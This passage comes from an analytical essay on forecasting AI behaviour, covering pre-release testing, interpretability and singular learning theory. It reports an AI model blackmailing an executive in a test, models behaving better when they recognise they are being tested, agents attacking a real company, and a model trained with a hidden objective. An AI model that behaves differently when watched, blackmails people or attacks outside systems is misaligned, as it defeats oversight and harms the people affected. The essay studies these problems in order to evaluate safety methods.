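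The table can't show which period is the right one. A forecaster who prefers the recent trend assumes that something about AI development changed around 2024 and has stayed changed. That may well be true, but she would need evidence about how developers now train their models.

### Whether tests predict conduct in use

A model's abilities don't determine how it will treat people, so developers forecast this by putting the model in various situations before release and recording what it does. They test the same model that people will use, rather than an ideal agent or a smaller model. Unlike a doctor with a patient, they can also run it thousands of times from the same starting point.

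But tests are often short and invented, while users may work with a model for hours, connect it to software the testers never saw, or try to make it misbehave. If a model makes more mistakes in long tasks and most test tasks are short, the tests will underestimate its error rate in use. Testers who know the mix of task lengths in use can correct for this with Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, as long as the model performs the same on tasks of a given length in both settings.

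Models may behave differently in a test than in real use because they sometimes recognise the test. An invented company or an improbable coincidence can give it away, and models have written in their reasoning that a situation is probably not real. In one test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive less often in runs where it wrote that it was being tested. Those runs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour.

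If recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, test results can mislead in a way that is hard to detect. Two models might both misbehave in 10 per cent of the situations they take to be real and 1 per cent of those they take to be tests. If one recognises half of its tests and the other nine-tenths, the first will misbehave in 5.5 per cent of tests and the second in 1.9 per cent. The second will look much safer, although the two would behave identically in use.

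More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. During a test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company.

Rare behaviour is hard to forecast even from a perfectly realistic test. If a model misbehaves in 0.3 per cent of cases, 1,000 tests still have a 5 per cent chance of revealing nothing. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 incidents daily. Developers can learn from those incidents and adjust their next forecast, as meteorologists do, but that forecast will often be about a new model, whose behaviour in use may differ from its behaviour in tests in new ways.

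### Looking inside the model

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain how a trained network works by identifying its parts and what they do. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare this to explanation in biology, where a mechanism is a set of parts organised so that their activities produce something. Knowing the mechanism tells a researcher more than a regularity does, because it shows how to change the result. If the same mechanism produces a model's behaviour in tests and in use, a forecaster who understands it could also predict what the model will do in untested situations.

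Some results are encouraging. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams knew there was something to find, and they also used ordinary tests and searched the training data, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone. Later that year Anthropic reported an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent being in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This is better evidence than the blackmail comparison that recognising a test affects behaviour, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause.

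In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. One popular interpretability tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a network's activity into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to something people can understand. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind found that these features were worse than a much simpler method at recognising harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. The simpler method also reads the network's internal activity, so the result is evidence against sparse autoencoders rather than against examining a network's internals in general.

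Another difficulty with sparse autoencoders is that, depending on the settings, researchers may find a single feature or several narrower ones in its place, and they have no principled way to choose. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for people who assume that a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level, and interpretability researchers could similarly use whichever description suits their purpose. On the same grounds, Williams and colleagues reject the charge that the field is reductionist.

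This seems right about explanation, but a forecaster has to choose a description before she knows which one will suit the new conditions. She can justify her choice only if forecasts based on it have succeeded in other new conditions. Williams and colleagues themselves insist that researchers need behavioural evidence to find mechanisms, so interpretability can't replace testing. Interpretability also has the weakness that process tracing had for aflatoxin. If researchers find one mechanism by which a model deceives people and see that it is inactive, the model may have another way to deceive them.

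### A mathematical theory of learning

Some researchers want a theory that predicts which mechanisms training will produce. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that testing can't be enough, because two networks can do equally well on their training data and work in different ways. Suppose that in an insurer's records every fraudulent claim lacks a receipt and every honest claim has one. A network that has learned to reject fraud will get the same score on those records as one that has learned to reject claims without receipts. But if a fraudster forges a receipt, the first network will reject the claim and the second will accept it.

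The theory they favour, *singular learning theory*, comes from the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It describes an ideal learner that starts with a range of possible solutions and updates its confidence in each by the rules of probability. Let u be a simple solution and v a more complex and more accurate one. After n examples, the learner's odds in favour of u over v are given roughly by

ln(odds) ≈ n(ℓᵥ − ℓᵤ) + (λᵥ − λᵤ) ln n,

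where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and its complexity is lower by 20. After 1,000 examples the right-hand side is −10 + 138 = 128, so the learner overwhelmingly prefers the simple solution. After 100,000 it is −1,000 + 230 = −770, and the learner overwhelmingly prefers the accurate one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution might be a dangerous one, and that training might stop while it is still ahead.

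Unlike the power-seeking theorem, this result concerns which solutions a learner will favour and not just how many there are. But most of the theory is about the ideal learner, and developers train networks by a different method, which may not find the solutions the ideal learner would prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to experiments in which the theory has been a useful guide to how networks develop. To forecast what a particular commercial model will do, someone would also have to identify the competing solutions inside it and measure their complexity.

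Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues address two objections, that such a theory is unnecessary and that it is out of reach. They reply that nobody should expect to manage a powerful and dangerous technology safely with only a shallow, empirical understanding of it, and that the project may be necessary even if it is difficult. This is a good argument for wanting the theory, but it doesn't show that researchers will have it in time. Weather forecasters can do without a full account of their models' errors because the atmosphere behaves much the same from year to year. AI developers change their training methods with almost every new model, and they have no comparable way to know which changes will make their old records useless.
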